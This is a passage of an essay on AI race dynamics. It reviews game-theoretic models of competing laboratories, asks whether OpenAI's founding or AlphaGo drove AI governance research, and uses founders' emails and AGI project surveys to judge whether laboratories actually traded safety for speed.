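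### Whether care always slows a developer down

Every precaution in the 2013 model lowers a team's score by a fixed amount. Real precautions may also benefit the company taking them, for instance by preventing a failure that would drive customers away. And a company can often withdraw a faulty product after releasing it.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, allowed for withdrawal. Two firms each decide whether to release a system now or test it privately and release it later. An early release wins a larger share of the market but reveals to everyone whether the system is safe. Competition can make the firms release too early. But when private tests are poor and the two systems are likely to share faults, each firm may wait for the other to release first, even though both would profit if both released early.

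Choi and colleagues also found that competitors are more likely to race to release too early when their systems are more alike. Laboratories that build on the same published code may well produce similar systems, so openness could hasten releases even if it brought in no new competitors. But the model is about products that a firm can recall, whereas the AI-risk community feared an accident that nobody could undo.

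In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of it from safety to speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that stays out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

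OpenAI's donors had pledged new money, so it did not simply take a share of a fixed pool. In this model, extra money always makes AGI arrive sooner, but its effect on risk depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra money can lower the risk because each firm can afford more safety work.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a cautious, publicly funded entrant can make the race safer in some circumstances, partly by encouraging private firms to slow down. This is the best support in any of these models for founding a laboratory to make AI safer. Under the 2013 rules, though, with no information, full enmity and a *µ* of 1.5, a third team that always took every precaution would still raise the risk from 25% to about 31%. Its AI would be safe if it won, but its presence would lower the other two teams' chances of winning, and they would respond by taking fewer precautions.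 An ordinary third team would raise the risk to 50%, so a great deal depends on whether the newcomer is more careful and stays that way.

### Disasters worse than defeat

In the 2013 model, a team with full enmity regards a rival's victory as just as bad as a disaster, so it has nothing to lose except its own success. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone would probably consider the disaster worse.

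*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which a disaster can be worse than losing. Two countries, one ahead of the other, each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If they think a catastrophe would do little harm compared with the benefit of winning, both race, especially when they are nearly level. If they think the harm would be great enough, both pause out of self-interest. Between these extremes, there are cases where each would pause if it trusted the other to, and others where the leader pauses while the other races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues saw little scope for a joint pause at present, but thought it was growing as more people came to see superintelligence as dangerous.

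*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reaches a less hopeful conclusion. Its model also has two countries, but they choose between an ordinary pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. Both are likely to speed up if the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived danger. If the perceived danger is greater, they may still speed up, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable. Abraham and colleagues criticised the 2013 model for not explaining why competitors invest in AI at all.

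*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of a shared disaster will not restrain anybody, because the harm would fall on everyone and so does not affect the decision to move first. The disagreement is about whether one competitor's restraint makes a disaster less likely. Restraint gains nothing if a rival will build the same dangerous machine a month later, but it may be worthwhile if the rival might also stop or use the time to make its machine safer.

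*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Every model in which developers are tempted to rush depends on a large reward for being first. A smaller reward would weaken both the case for racing and the case against OpenAI.

### Rivals who watch one another

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level only once, but real laboratories can see at least some of what their rivals do and respond to it.

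*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. A disaster is possible only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that research. When the danger is too high for racing to last, the firms can keep to a safe pace without outside enforcement. At intermediate levels of danger, they may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms' systems are hidden, because a firm that breaks the pace can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Public information therefore has a benefit that could not arise in the 2013 model, where teams make no promises to each other.

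*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment on how people behave in such a situation. The 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half steps, but unsafe choices raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, and people were no more careful when it was 90% than when it was 60%. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one, which resembles the gradual erosion of safety that Armstrong and colleagues described. The effect of being behind was less certain, since it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

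These patterns came from exploratory work after the experiment's two planned hypotheses had failed. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a global disaster would hurt others too. The experiment never had more than two players, so it offers no evidence about the effect of adding a third.

### More laboratories in today's industry

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives the most detailed recent estimate of the effect of adding a laboratory. In its model, each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable during a final period of rapid progress. A catastrophe would hurt them all, but each laboratory considers only the part of the danger it creates that falls on itself. Arriving early also improves its chance of winning the market.

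| Laboratories | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of the final period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

None of these percentages is a forecast, because the figures for three laboratories are assumptions taken from a scenario and the rest follow from them. The more informative result is that adding a third laboratory does far more damage than adding a fourth, and adding a fifth does none because by then every laboratory is already spending as much as it can on research.

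In that calculation, the total danger at a given pace of work is the same however many laboratories there are. If each additional laboratory adds its own danger instead, individual laboratories may slow down as more join. The total risk still rose in every case calculated, from one laboratory to five.

In this model, if every laboratory published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace they would have chosen together, at which the probability of catastrophe is 6%. Alexander and Bostrom had feared that openness would make a race closer, but here complete openness removes the reason to race. This holds only if every laboratory does so and no outsider uses the findings to compete. OpenAI could promise to publish its own work, but it could not make Google do the same.

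A newcomer may have selfish reasons to publish even so. In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) treated openness as a move in the race. They assumed that a team cares only about how far it is ahead of or behind its strongest rival. Releasing its work brings help from outsiders but also helps its rivals, so the team gains if the outside help is worth more than what it gives that strongest rival. This is most likely for a team that is well behind, since its work is of little use to the leaders. The benefits that Mladenovic and colleagues listed include a better reputation and easier recruitment, which Sutskever also had in mind.

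## The view that AlphaGo and governments mattered more than OpenAI

OpenAI may have made little difference to AI governance research. On this view, scholars took up the subject because AI was improving fast and governments had begun to notice, and both would have happened even if Musk and Altman had never started OpenAI. The best test case is Allan Dafoe, a Yale political scientist who helped set up an Oxford group in 2016 and became its director. The group became the main early one in the field, and Dafoe cited AlphaGo when explaining what had brought him to the subject.

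### What AlphaGo showed

Older game-playing programs mostly followed rules of thumb written by experts. As Dafoe explained in a 2017 talk in Boston, DeepMind instead built AlphaGo by training a neural network on a large number of human games until it could predict the players' moves, then having it play about 10 million games against itself. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, and DeepMind published the result the following January. In March 2016 it won four games out of five against Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo had beaten Fan two months before OpenAI launched, so OpenAI can't have contributed to this progress.

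In January 2017, in *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, Bostrom asked what would probably happen if somebody developed human-level general AI. Before giving his answer, "Superintelligence", he showed a slide of Lee's remarks. Lee had expected to win "by a near landslide", but he was very surprised to lose the first game, speechless after the second, and felt powerless by the third. He had judged AlphaGo by its games against Fan, and it had improved a great deal in five months. Bostrom's point was presumably that a machine may not stay near human level for long, and that even an expert can misjudge how close it is.

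Go has fixed rules and every game has a clear winner, so a program can practise millions of times and be scored on each attempt. Nobody can practise diplomacy or biology this way. The AlphaGo match was therefore much better evidence that AI was progressing quickly than that general AI was near.

### Why Dafoe changed subject

Dafoe's own biography gives "2016 (AlphaGo)" as the date of his move from great-power politics to AI. The Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe* likewise dates his research at Yale on peace between great powers to before 2016. He told the story more fully on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. Wiblin and Harris (2018) published the interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, in May 2018, but Dafoe gave it in late 2017, less than two years after the AlphaGo match.

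He said that for years, when he talked to friends about AI and the future of humanity, he had often ended by telling them not to worry because machines were still worse than people at Go. He reasoned that if computers couldn't win a well-defined two-player game, they wouldn't be running a country for some time. He called Go his "canary in the coal mine", and AlphaGo removed this reassurance. He had planned to start working on AI once he had tenure, but he now decided he couldn't wait and contacted Bostrom.

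This is good evidence about Dafoe's motives, because he volunteered the story soon after the events, before OpenAI was famous enough to distort people's memories much. But his interest in AI predated AlphaGo. He had followed Garry Kasparov's chess matches against the computer Deep Blue, and as an undergraduate he had read Ray Kurzweil's forecasts of ever more powerful computers and looked for a way to study the subject. He carried out an old plan early because of AlphaGo's match. He also needed somewhere to go, and Oxford had an institute working on superintelligence and, since 2015, money for a strategy centre.

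Dafoe's work on war had also prepared him for the subject. In the Boston talk he argued that people who want to reduce the harm from war should study the largest wars, even though they are rare, because the Second World War accounts for most battle deaths in the period he showed. A future war could kill billions. If a billion people could live on Earth at a time for a billion years, a disaster that ended humanity would also prevent about 10,000 trillion future lives. Even a small chance of such a disaster would then deserve attention, and Dafoe thought advanced AI posed such a risk. This argument does not depend on who was building AI in 2015.

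Dafoe was less definite about what had attracted other people. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested AlphaGo and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Dafoe agreed that both had been very important. Because Wiblin named these two himself, Dafoe's not mentioning OpenAI is weaker evidence than it would be if the question had been open. Dafoe himself thought governance research had grown for the same reasons as technical safety research, about two years later. He said AI researchers saw the problem first, while social scientists and policymakers were further away from it. He recalled several people saying at a conference in January 2017 that AI strategy was where AI safety had been two years before, at the time of the Puerto Rico meeting.

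If he was right about the delay, governance research would have grown after 2016 even without OpenAI. It might have grown without AlphaGo too, though probably more slowly and perhaps without Dafoe.

### The 2018 research agenda

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) divided what the new field should study into three parts, which he compared to parts of city planning. The *technical landscape* covers what AI might be able to do, how soon, and how hard it will be to make safe, much as a planner needs to know the price and strength of steel. *AI politics* covers what companies, governments and the public want and how they may harm one another in pursuing it, as developers, residents and businesses do in a city. *AI ideal governance* covers what these groups would build if they could cooperate, like a city's master plan.

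Dafoe justified the research by pointing to how large the possible changes were and how few people were studying them. In a survey of AI researchers he had helped run, the median respondent gave roughly a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within a decade, and 25% within two. He also wrote that leaders of governments and firms were asking for advice. He did not give OpenAI's founding as a reason. The agenda lists the company among several organisations that work on AI safety and cites a few of its posts in footnotes.

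Two subsections in the chapter on international security deal directly with races, and they fill about four of the agenda's 53 pages. In the first, Dafoe often writes of "teams", which could be laboratories or countries, and draws on FHI's 2013 race model. He asks whether a race becomes more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks, and cites an economic model by Johannes Hörner in which competition is most intense when competitors are far apart. He also asks whether a team could keep its lead by closing off its research, and what difference it would make if that team were a state.

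The subsection on how to avoid or end a race is mainly about states. It describes four kinds of international agency, each more powerful than the one before:

- an agency that sets safety standards;
- one that also checks whether countries comply, so that others can punish those that don't;
- one that can enforce the rules itself;
- one that controls the development of dangerous AI, as the United States proposed for atomic energy after the Second World War.

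Dafoe thought the weakest of these agreements was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. A stronger agreement would be harder to reach, because countries would struggle to define and verify compliance, and a country that cheated might gain a great deal. But a shared fear of catastrophe could give them an unusually strong reason to agree, and he considered relations between China and the West fairly cooperative compared with those in earlier arms races.

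Laboratories are most prominent at the start of the agenda. Dafoe asks readers to imagine that, a year from now, a leading laboratory concludes that a big push could give it superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber operations, persuasion or science within 6 to 24 months. He defines the AI governance problem as preparing for this situation and for other high-stakes effects of advanced AI. He also says the risk of building a system with the wrong goals is probably much greater if "labs and countries" are racing. Although the crisis may begin in a company, Dafoe looks mostly to governments to prevent or resolve it.

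Dafoe gives little space to openness, which the launch had made prominent. He raises it in a short discussion of whether governments might restrict AI research, citing Bostrom's paper and Krakovna's essay. Following Bostrom, he suggests that if a race is likely, the leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading.

People connected with OpenAI did help with the agenda. Dafoe gave special thanks to Amodei, who worked there by then, and Karnofsky, who sat on its board, along with Bostrom, Shulman and others who had written about AI before OpenAI existed. The acknowledgments show that people at OpenAI took part in discussions of AI governance, but not that the company started them.

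The group's other work was similar. GovAI (2018), the annual report of what was by then called the Center for the Governance of AI, lists ten main publications for the year, including a study of China's AI strategy, a paper on whether growing investment in a conflict favours attack or defence, and a reading list on AI and international security. None of the ten summaries mentions OpenAI or openness. In the report, the center thanks three funders by name: Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute. All three had committed money to research on AI's risks or effects before OpenAI's launch, and so before AlphaGo's victory over Lee. The abstract for the Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme*, a $276,000 grant to Dafoe, gives much the same reasons as his agenda, namely that AGI may arrive this century and that academics had hardly studied the institutions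 it would require.

Dafoe is not a neutral test case, however, because a scholar of great powers who founds a research group will probably hire people to study great powers. Brundage, who was at FHI in the same period, worked on openness. The agenda is therefore stronger evidence that governance research could grow without OpenAI as its subject than that OpenAI influenced no one in the field.

### China's plan and the interest of governments

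In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a national plan to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Jeffrey Ding, a researcher in Dafoe's group, examined China's strategy in one of the 2018 publications. According to GovAI's summary, the government had made AI a top-level priority and Chinese firms were investing heavily in it. China's push into AI gave governance researchers a second large competitor to study and gave other governments a reason to want the research.

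AlphaGo may also have contributed to this. In a footnote, Dafoe called it the closest thing so far to a "Sputnik moment" for AI, though mostly for people in China, Japan, South Korea and other places where Go has great prestige. American intelligence agencies had known about Soviet progress before Sputnik was launched in 1957, but the public reaction to the satellite led the United States to reorganise its technology policy within months. If AlphaGo affected Beijing in a similar way, it helps to explain both Dafoe's change of career and the Chinese plan. But Ding's report also relates China's AI strategy to its earlier science and technology plans, which suggests that China might have produced a similar plan without a shock.

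Two months after the plan, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Dafoe thought this remark had done more than anything else to start public talk of an AI arms race between countries. Putin apparently made it off the cuff while commenting on the students' science projects. Dafoe worried about the attention it received because belief in a race can be enough to produce one. A government that thinks AI has no military importance must still prepare if it believes a rival thinks otherwise. Putin also said Russia would share its AI with the world, which reminded Dafoe of OpenAI's early position. In the interview, OpenAI comes up only in passing.

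Dafoe considered it hyperbole to describe competition between companies as an arms race. Google and Facebook competed for staff, he said, but their rivalry was not military. He emphasised the danger of conflict between countries. *Governing the AI Revolution*, CISAC's abstract of a talk he gave at Stanford, uses an international arms race as its example of a dangerous conflict.

Neither China's plan nor Putin's remark can have started the research, because Dafoe's group was already at work in 2016 and he finished the first draft of the agenda in the month that China published its plan. There were earlier signs of official interest. *Governing the AI Revolution*, an early set of Dafoe's slides, reproduces the cover of an American report from February 2017 on how Chinese investors were gaining access to US technology. But it is easier to show that governments helped the field to grow. By 2018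 Dafoe was giving several talks a month, including evidence to the European Parliament's security and defence subcommittee. *Select Recorded Talks* also lists talks to senior Canadian officials and a parliamentary group in Britain.

### The rising cost of computing

Governance research is more useful when there are identifiable organisations to govern. In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong worried that inspectors would have to look almost everywhere. By 2018, there was evidence that the most advanced AI systems would need so much computing power that few organisations could afford them.

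Dafoe's agenda cites a calculation by Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI that the computing used to train leading systems had doubled every three and a half months for five years, a nearly elevenfold increase each year. The agenda also cites an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar could buy doubled every three to five years over a similar period, a gain of roughly 15 to 26% a year. If both trends held and developers paid ordinary prices, the cost of the largest training runs would rise about ninefold each year. At that rate, a $100,000 run would be followed three years later by one costing roughly $70 million. Specialised chips reduced the real increase, and no company could have sustained that rate for long, but costs were clearly rising.

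A developer that spends such sums needs investors, chips and data centres, all of which governments can find and regulate. Training also takes far more computing than running the finished system, up to 100 million times as much by Dafoe's estimate. He pointed out that whoever trained the first AGI might therefore have enough machines to run 10 million copies of it. Those copies would make the developer very powerful, but governments would probably already know about an organisation with that many machines.

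Dafoe used the figures on computing as material for forecasting AI progress. He did not say that they had drawn him or anyone else into the field, and Amodei and Hernandez did not publish theirs until May 2018. Rising costs therefore better explain why policy research came to look practical than why it began. The five-year trend had little to do with OpenAI's founding, although OpenAI's researchers measured it.

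### AlphaGo as a laboratory's success

AlphaGo is hard to treat as an alternative to the fear of a race between laboratories, because a laboratory, DeepMind, built it. Dafoe himself said that the result had surprised the world less because of a technical breakthrough than because DeepMind had put a lot of talent and resources into Go without others realising. Anyone who accepted this explanation had reason to wonder what else DeepMind was working on, and a rival laboratory had reason to hurry.

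Bostrom's January 2017 talk supports this reading. He used Lee's defeat to introduce superintelligence, then discussed the gap between the leading developer and its nearest follower. He suggested that the gap might be a couple of years if developers shared little, a few months if they shared a lot, and zero if they shared everything. He recommended openness for the time being, but wanted leading groups to prepare to coordinate their research later and to withhold it until sharing was safe. AlphaGo gave the talk its urgency, but the problem he discussed was the one he had taken up after OpenAI's launch.

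In the same month, ten months after the match, DeepMind's head, Hassabis, said that developers should avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which they cut corners on safety, and that this would be especially hard once national governments were involved. This warning, which covered companies as well as countries, was Dafoe's favourite statement of the danger, and he used it in his slides, in the Boston talk and in the 80,000 Hours interview. In Boston he also named Hassabis and Altman as two people already asking what voting rule should decide how to use a superintelligence. Dafoe later advised Hassabis and Legg informally, and he left the Oxford group to join DeepMind, as he told 80,000 Hours in a second interview.

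However, AlphaGo was more worrying because DeepMind now had competitors, including OpenAI. If the result had shown only that one careful company was far ahead, it might have reassured people who feared haste. AlphaGo and OpenAI's launch may have reinforced each other, since AlphaGo made advanced AI seem nearer and the launch made it less likely that a single laboratory would be left to develop it slowly. Dafoe's history cannot separate the two effects, because he started work on AI after both events.

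It does suggest that his interest in competition was older than either. His master's thesis was about how far technology determines the course of history, and one of its cases was nineteenth-century Japan, whose rulers tried to keep the country closed until American warships arrived. He concluded that military and economic competition limits a society's freedom to choose how it lives. In the second interview he applied the same idea to technology in general, saying that a new invention only opens a door and competition forces people through it.

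## Whether a race among laboratories had really begun

People who credit OpenAI's launch with starting AI governance research usually assume that it changed how AI laboratories behaved. Doubters can reply that the laboratories were doing what technology companies always do, and that "race" was a dramatic name for it. The two sides disagree partly because "race" can mean competing for staff, trying to reach AGI first, or giving up safety to win. Alexander and Bostrom feared that developers would give up safety, but high salaries and ambition don't prove that they had begun to.

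### Competition for researchers

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' private emails public. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that recruitment was the founders' most pressing worry at the launch. Three days before it, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. In their draft, they admitted that OpenAI would pay less than others.

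On the morning of 11 December 2015, two hours before OpenAI's launch was due to be announced, Altman wrote to Musk that he had "just got word" that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI the next day "to try to kill it". He said DeepMind had been "literally cornering people" at the NIPS conference in Montreal, and asked whether Musk objected to raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given a firm yes, and offered to call anyone who was hesitating. Altman replied at 12.15 that Sutskever had just given his word.

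Altman was passing on a rumour, and he had a reason to make it sound serious, since he was asking a major donor to accept a higher wage bill. But the raises did happen. In February 2016 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI had increased the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 the day after the launch. It had also asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers. Brockman listed what he knew of pay elsewhere:

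| Employer | Annual pay or offer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, founding team | $275,000, plus Y Combinator stock |
| OpenAI, new recruits | $175,000, plus a bonus of about $125,000 or the equivalent in stock |
| DeepMind, offer to a member of OpenAI's founding team | $250,000 |
| Apple, offers to researchers | $550,000 in cash |
| Google, pay of a researcher OpenAI wanted | $165,000, plus $600,000 in stock |
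| Facebook, pay of another researcher OpenAI wanted | $800,000, much of it in stock |
| Facebook, spoken offer to a member of OpenAI's founding team | about $1.25 million |

The only DeepMind offer on the list is lower than what OpenAI was paying by then, although Brockman didn't say when DeepMind made it. The man who received it thought he could easily get $300,000. The largest sums came from Facebook. OpenAI was also bidding in this market, but it asked some people to take a large pay cut, so it can hardly have been the main reason pay was so high.

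Outsiders could see the competition too. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) wrote *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* in November 2017 to warn about the risks of both a real race and talk of one. In it, they accepted that companies were competing for a limited pool of talented researchers.

### The fear that DeepMind would win

In an email on February 19, 2016, Musk wrote that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" was rising every year. He thought it would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though perhaps not 50%. He wanted OpenAI to have a "high sense of urgency" and achieve something significant within six to nine months, so that talented people around the world would notice. Three days later he told Brockman that OpenAI had to hire the best people in the world or "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he thought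 its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

Musk, OpenAI's main backer, was alarmed, but Sutskever, its research director, was much calmer. He replied that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing. He listed several unsolved problems, including learning from unlabelled data and applying what a system has learned in one task to another, and added that OpenAI was doing badly with language. He promised a respectable result within Musk's deadline, but said one big enough to change the field would be harder and take longer.

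Musk wrote these messages within weeks of DeepMind's announcement that AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion. He didn't mention Go, but he said DeepMind was "obviously making major progress". AlphaGo may therefore have intensified the rivalry.

In 2017 the founders were still worried about who would control AGI. *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes a letter from that September in which Brockman and Sutskever recalled Musk's concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They raised the same concern about Musk, writing that he had shown them that absolute control was extremely important to him and that it was a bad idea to give OpenAI a structure under which he could become a dictator if he chose. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation.

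This is fairly good evidence that at least some of OpenAI's leaders believed they were competing to reach AGI before DeepMind. They were writing to colleagues at the time and had no obvious reason to pretend. Altman's wish, in May 2015, for someone other than Google to get there first is consistent with this. Still, the founders did not put winning above everything. In September 2016 Microsoft proposed to sell OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, and Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous. He thought that not looking like a marketing tool for Microsoft was worth much more than the $50 million OpenAI would save.

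The record is also one-sided. Almost all of these messages are from OpenAI's founders, and OpenAI published some of them to defend itself in court. Their claims about DeepMind's intentions are mostly rumour or fear. Hassabis warned Musk in January 2016 that openness was dangerous, which shows that he disliked OpenAI's plan but not that he was hurrying to beat it.

None of this correspondence was public in 2016. Bostrom finished his paper on openness in April of that year, two months after Musk's outburst about DeepMind, and there is no sign that he knew of it. He knew DeepMind's founders, so he may have heard something similar from them. Most researchers had to judge from the launch, published results and private conversations like those that had given Alexander the impression of growing competition. The emails show that some of these researchers' suspicions were right, but could not have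 prompted their work.

### Musk's view in 2026

Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in 2026 and ended in a verdict in May. The court was deciding whether OpenAI had wronged Musk, so the verdict doesn't show whether the laboratories had been racing a decade earlier. The documents from the case are more useful for answering that question.

Two months later, Musk said in an interview with the editor of *The Economist* that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He thought that founding OpenAI, and the later split that produced its competitor Anthropic, had unintentionally accelerated the race he had hoped to slow. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* reported that in the same interview he called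 for the leading companies to talk every few weeks about safety and security.

Musk's remark is more credible than a boast would be, because he was admitting that his own project had backfired. But he had reasons to criticise OpenAI by then, since he had sued it and ran a competing AI company. His remark also covers the whole decade, including the departure of Anthropic's founders, which happened years after the first research on races and openness.

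It also doesn't match what he wrote at the time. In April 2016 he told a journalist that the wise course was to approach AI with caution and make sure that no one company or person controlled it, and that this was why he and the others had created OpenAI. He didn't mention slowing a race, and two months earlier he had told his colleagues to hurry. If he hoped to slow anything in those years, it was DeepMind's progress towards sole control of AI, which he tried to slow by building a faster competitor.

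### Counting the competitors

In the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the danger usually grows with the number of teams, so it matters how many there were. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to list every active project that aimed to build AGI and compare their goals and attention to safety. Baum used only public information, including eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, earlier technical surveys and web searches. He found 45 projects in 30 countries. Three years later, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 in 37 countries.

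Nearly all of the 60% increase between these totals, three years apart, came from a more thorough search. For the second survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They concluded that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017. By 2020, 13 of those had stopped and 15 new ones had appeared.

| | Projects on the 2017 list | 2017 recount | 2020 |
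|---|---|---|---|
| Active projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| At least partly in a private company | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| At least partly in a university | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Large projects | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Projects with dedicated work on safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |

Nobody had made a comparable count before OpenAI's launch, so the surveys can't show whether the launch increased the number of competitors. A project counted as active in 2017 if it had any activity between 2015 and 2017, a period that includes months before and after the announcement.

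The surveys are more informative about the projects' size. Some projects appeared to be one person's hobby, while the largest had more than 100 full-time staff. Fitzgerald and colleagues classed only four as large. Two, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were academic projects in Lausanne that shared a research strategy and had been started by the same scientist. The other two were DeepMind and OpenAI. Baum had already listed OpenAI among the three largest in November 2017, less than two years after its launch.

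In the 2013 model, with full enmity, a *µ* of 1.5 and no information about capabilities, 70 teams would produce a 98% risk of disaster, compared with 50% for three. But the model gives every team the same chance of being strong, and a hobbyist did not have the same chance as DeepMind. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged that staff numbers are only a rough guide to a project's ability, since a small team might have the better idea. Even so, the counts fit the claim that OpenAI's arrival gave DeepMind a serious rival much better than they fit the idea of dozens of evenly matched laboratories.

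The answer also depends on who qualifies as a competitor. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning unless they said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to survey. They also excluded Google Brain, Google's other main AI group, because they judged that it worked mostly on narrower systems. They searched carefully for an AGI project at Apple and found none, although Brockman had described Apple as "a bit desperate" and said it was offering people $550,000. A company could evidently pay a great deal for AI researchers without trying to build AGI.

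Fitzgerald and colleagues doubted that the field was as competitive as writers on AI risk often assumed. Many projects shared staff or a parent organisation, and DeepMind and OpenAI were working together on safety research. The projects that only the second survey had found, however, tended to have fewer such connections. More than half of the projects said they wanted to benefit humanity, which might make them less determined to beat one another. But stated goals are weak evidence of harmony, because OpenAI and DeepMind could both sincerely want to benefit humanity and still disagree about which of them should have the power to do it.

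### Whether anyone gave up safety for speed

The released emails show plenty of urgency but contain no proposal to skip a test or drop a precaution. When Musk asked for faster results in February 2016, he added that OpenAI should not rush to hire weak people. The founders had also discussed a bylaw that would let the board block the release of dangerous technology. The emails are limited evidence, because they are only a selection and engineers may cut corners without telling the founders. But there were also few precautions to drop at the time. By Sutskever's account, AI still lacked the basic ideas it needed. Systems that played games badly did not need months of testing to see whether they might escape human control.

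Many projects across the field neglected safety. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues found 18 projects with dedicated work on AGI safety and 12 that acknowledged the problem without doing much about it. Another four dismissed it, and the remaining 38 had no identifiable public position, though some of them may have done safety work in private. The recounted figures for 2017 were almost the same, at 16, 11, 4 and 39 respectively.

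Another explanation fits these figures at least as well as a race does. Of the projects based only in universities, 5 of 13 had either worked on safety or acknowledged the problem, compared with 19 of 42 based only in companies, a slightly larger share. Academics had less commercial reason to hurry, so they should have done better if racing were the main cause of neglect. The projects least interested in safety were often those that saw AGI as an intellectual challenge. Their leaders apparently did not think their machines were dangerous, which is a different problem from ignoring a known danger in order to win.

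The evidence from 2015 to 2018 therefore strongly supports the claim that laboratories competed for staff. It gives reasonable support to the claim that OpenAI's leaders wanted to reach AGI before DeepMind, but very little to the claim that either laboratory gave up safety to do so. Concern about haste is easier to find later. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes Anthropic's founders as researchers who left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them, after it released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. People who expected a dangerous race in 2015 may have been right, but early. Researchers who want to prevent a race also have good reason to begin before anybody cuts corners.

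### When talk of a race is the danger

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh treated talk of a race as a risk in its own right, alongside the risk of a real one. This gave doubters a better argument than claiming that nothing was happening. They feared that developers would cut corners on safety and governance, or that conflict would become more likely. They asked what the research community could do about this, and suggested describing AI development in ways that would encourage cooperation. The paper shared the best-paper award at a conference on AI and ethics in February 2018.

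Dafoe likewise worried that governments could start a race just by believing they were in one. Laboratories could do the same if one sped up because it wrongly thought its rival was hurrying, then took the rival's response as proof.

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which cites Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that an AI race had long been under way in practice, even if people discussed it less openly. It adds that the race makes precautions and dialogue between companies less likely, whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality", and recommends that people stop thinking in terms of insiders and outsiders.

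The clearest early example of a doubtful claim about an AI race comes from OpenAI. Transformer repeats a report in *The New Yorker* that in 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that the claim was "a sales pitch". In 2015, Altman had also compared the laboratory he wanted to start to the Manhattan Project.

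The surveys give the official some support. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government AGI project anywhere in 2020. China led only five of the 72 projects and was a partner in four more, and six of those nine also involved the United States. They searched mainly in English and could have missed secret programmes, but the projects they found looked more like cooperation than a contest.

In a 2025 article for The Wire China, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued that most influential advisers to the Chinese government did not think AGI was imminent. They said China's leaders had not made it a national priority and mainly wanted AI to help the economy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim in another 2025 work, *The Most Dangerous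 Fiction*, that the story of China racing for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and adds that China might feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

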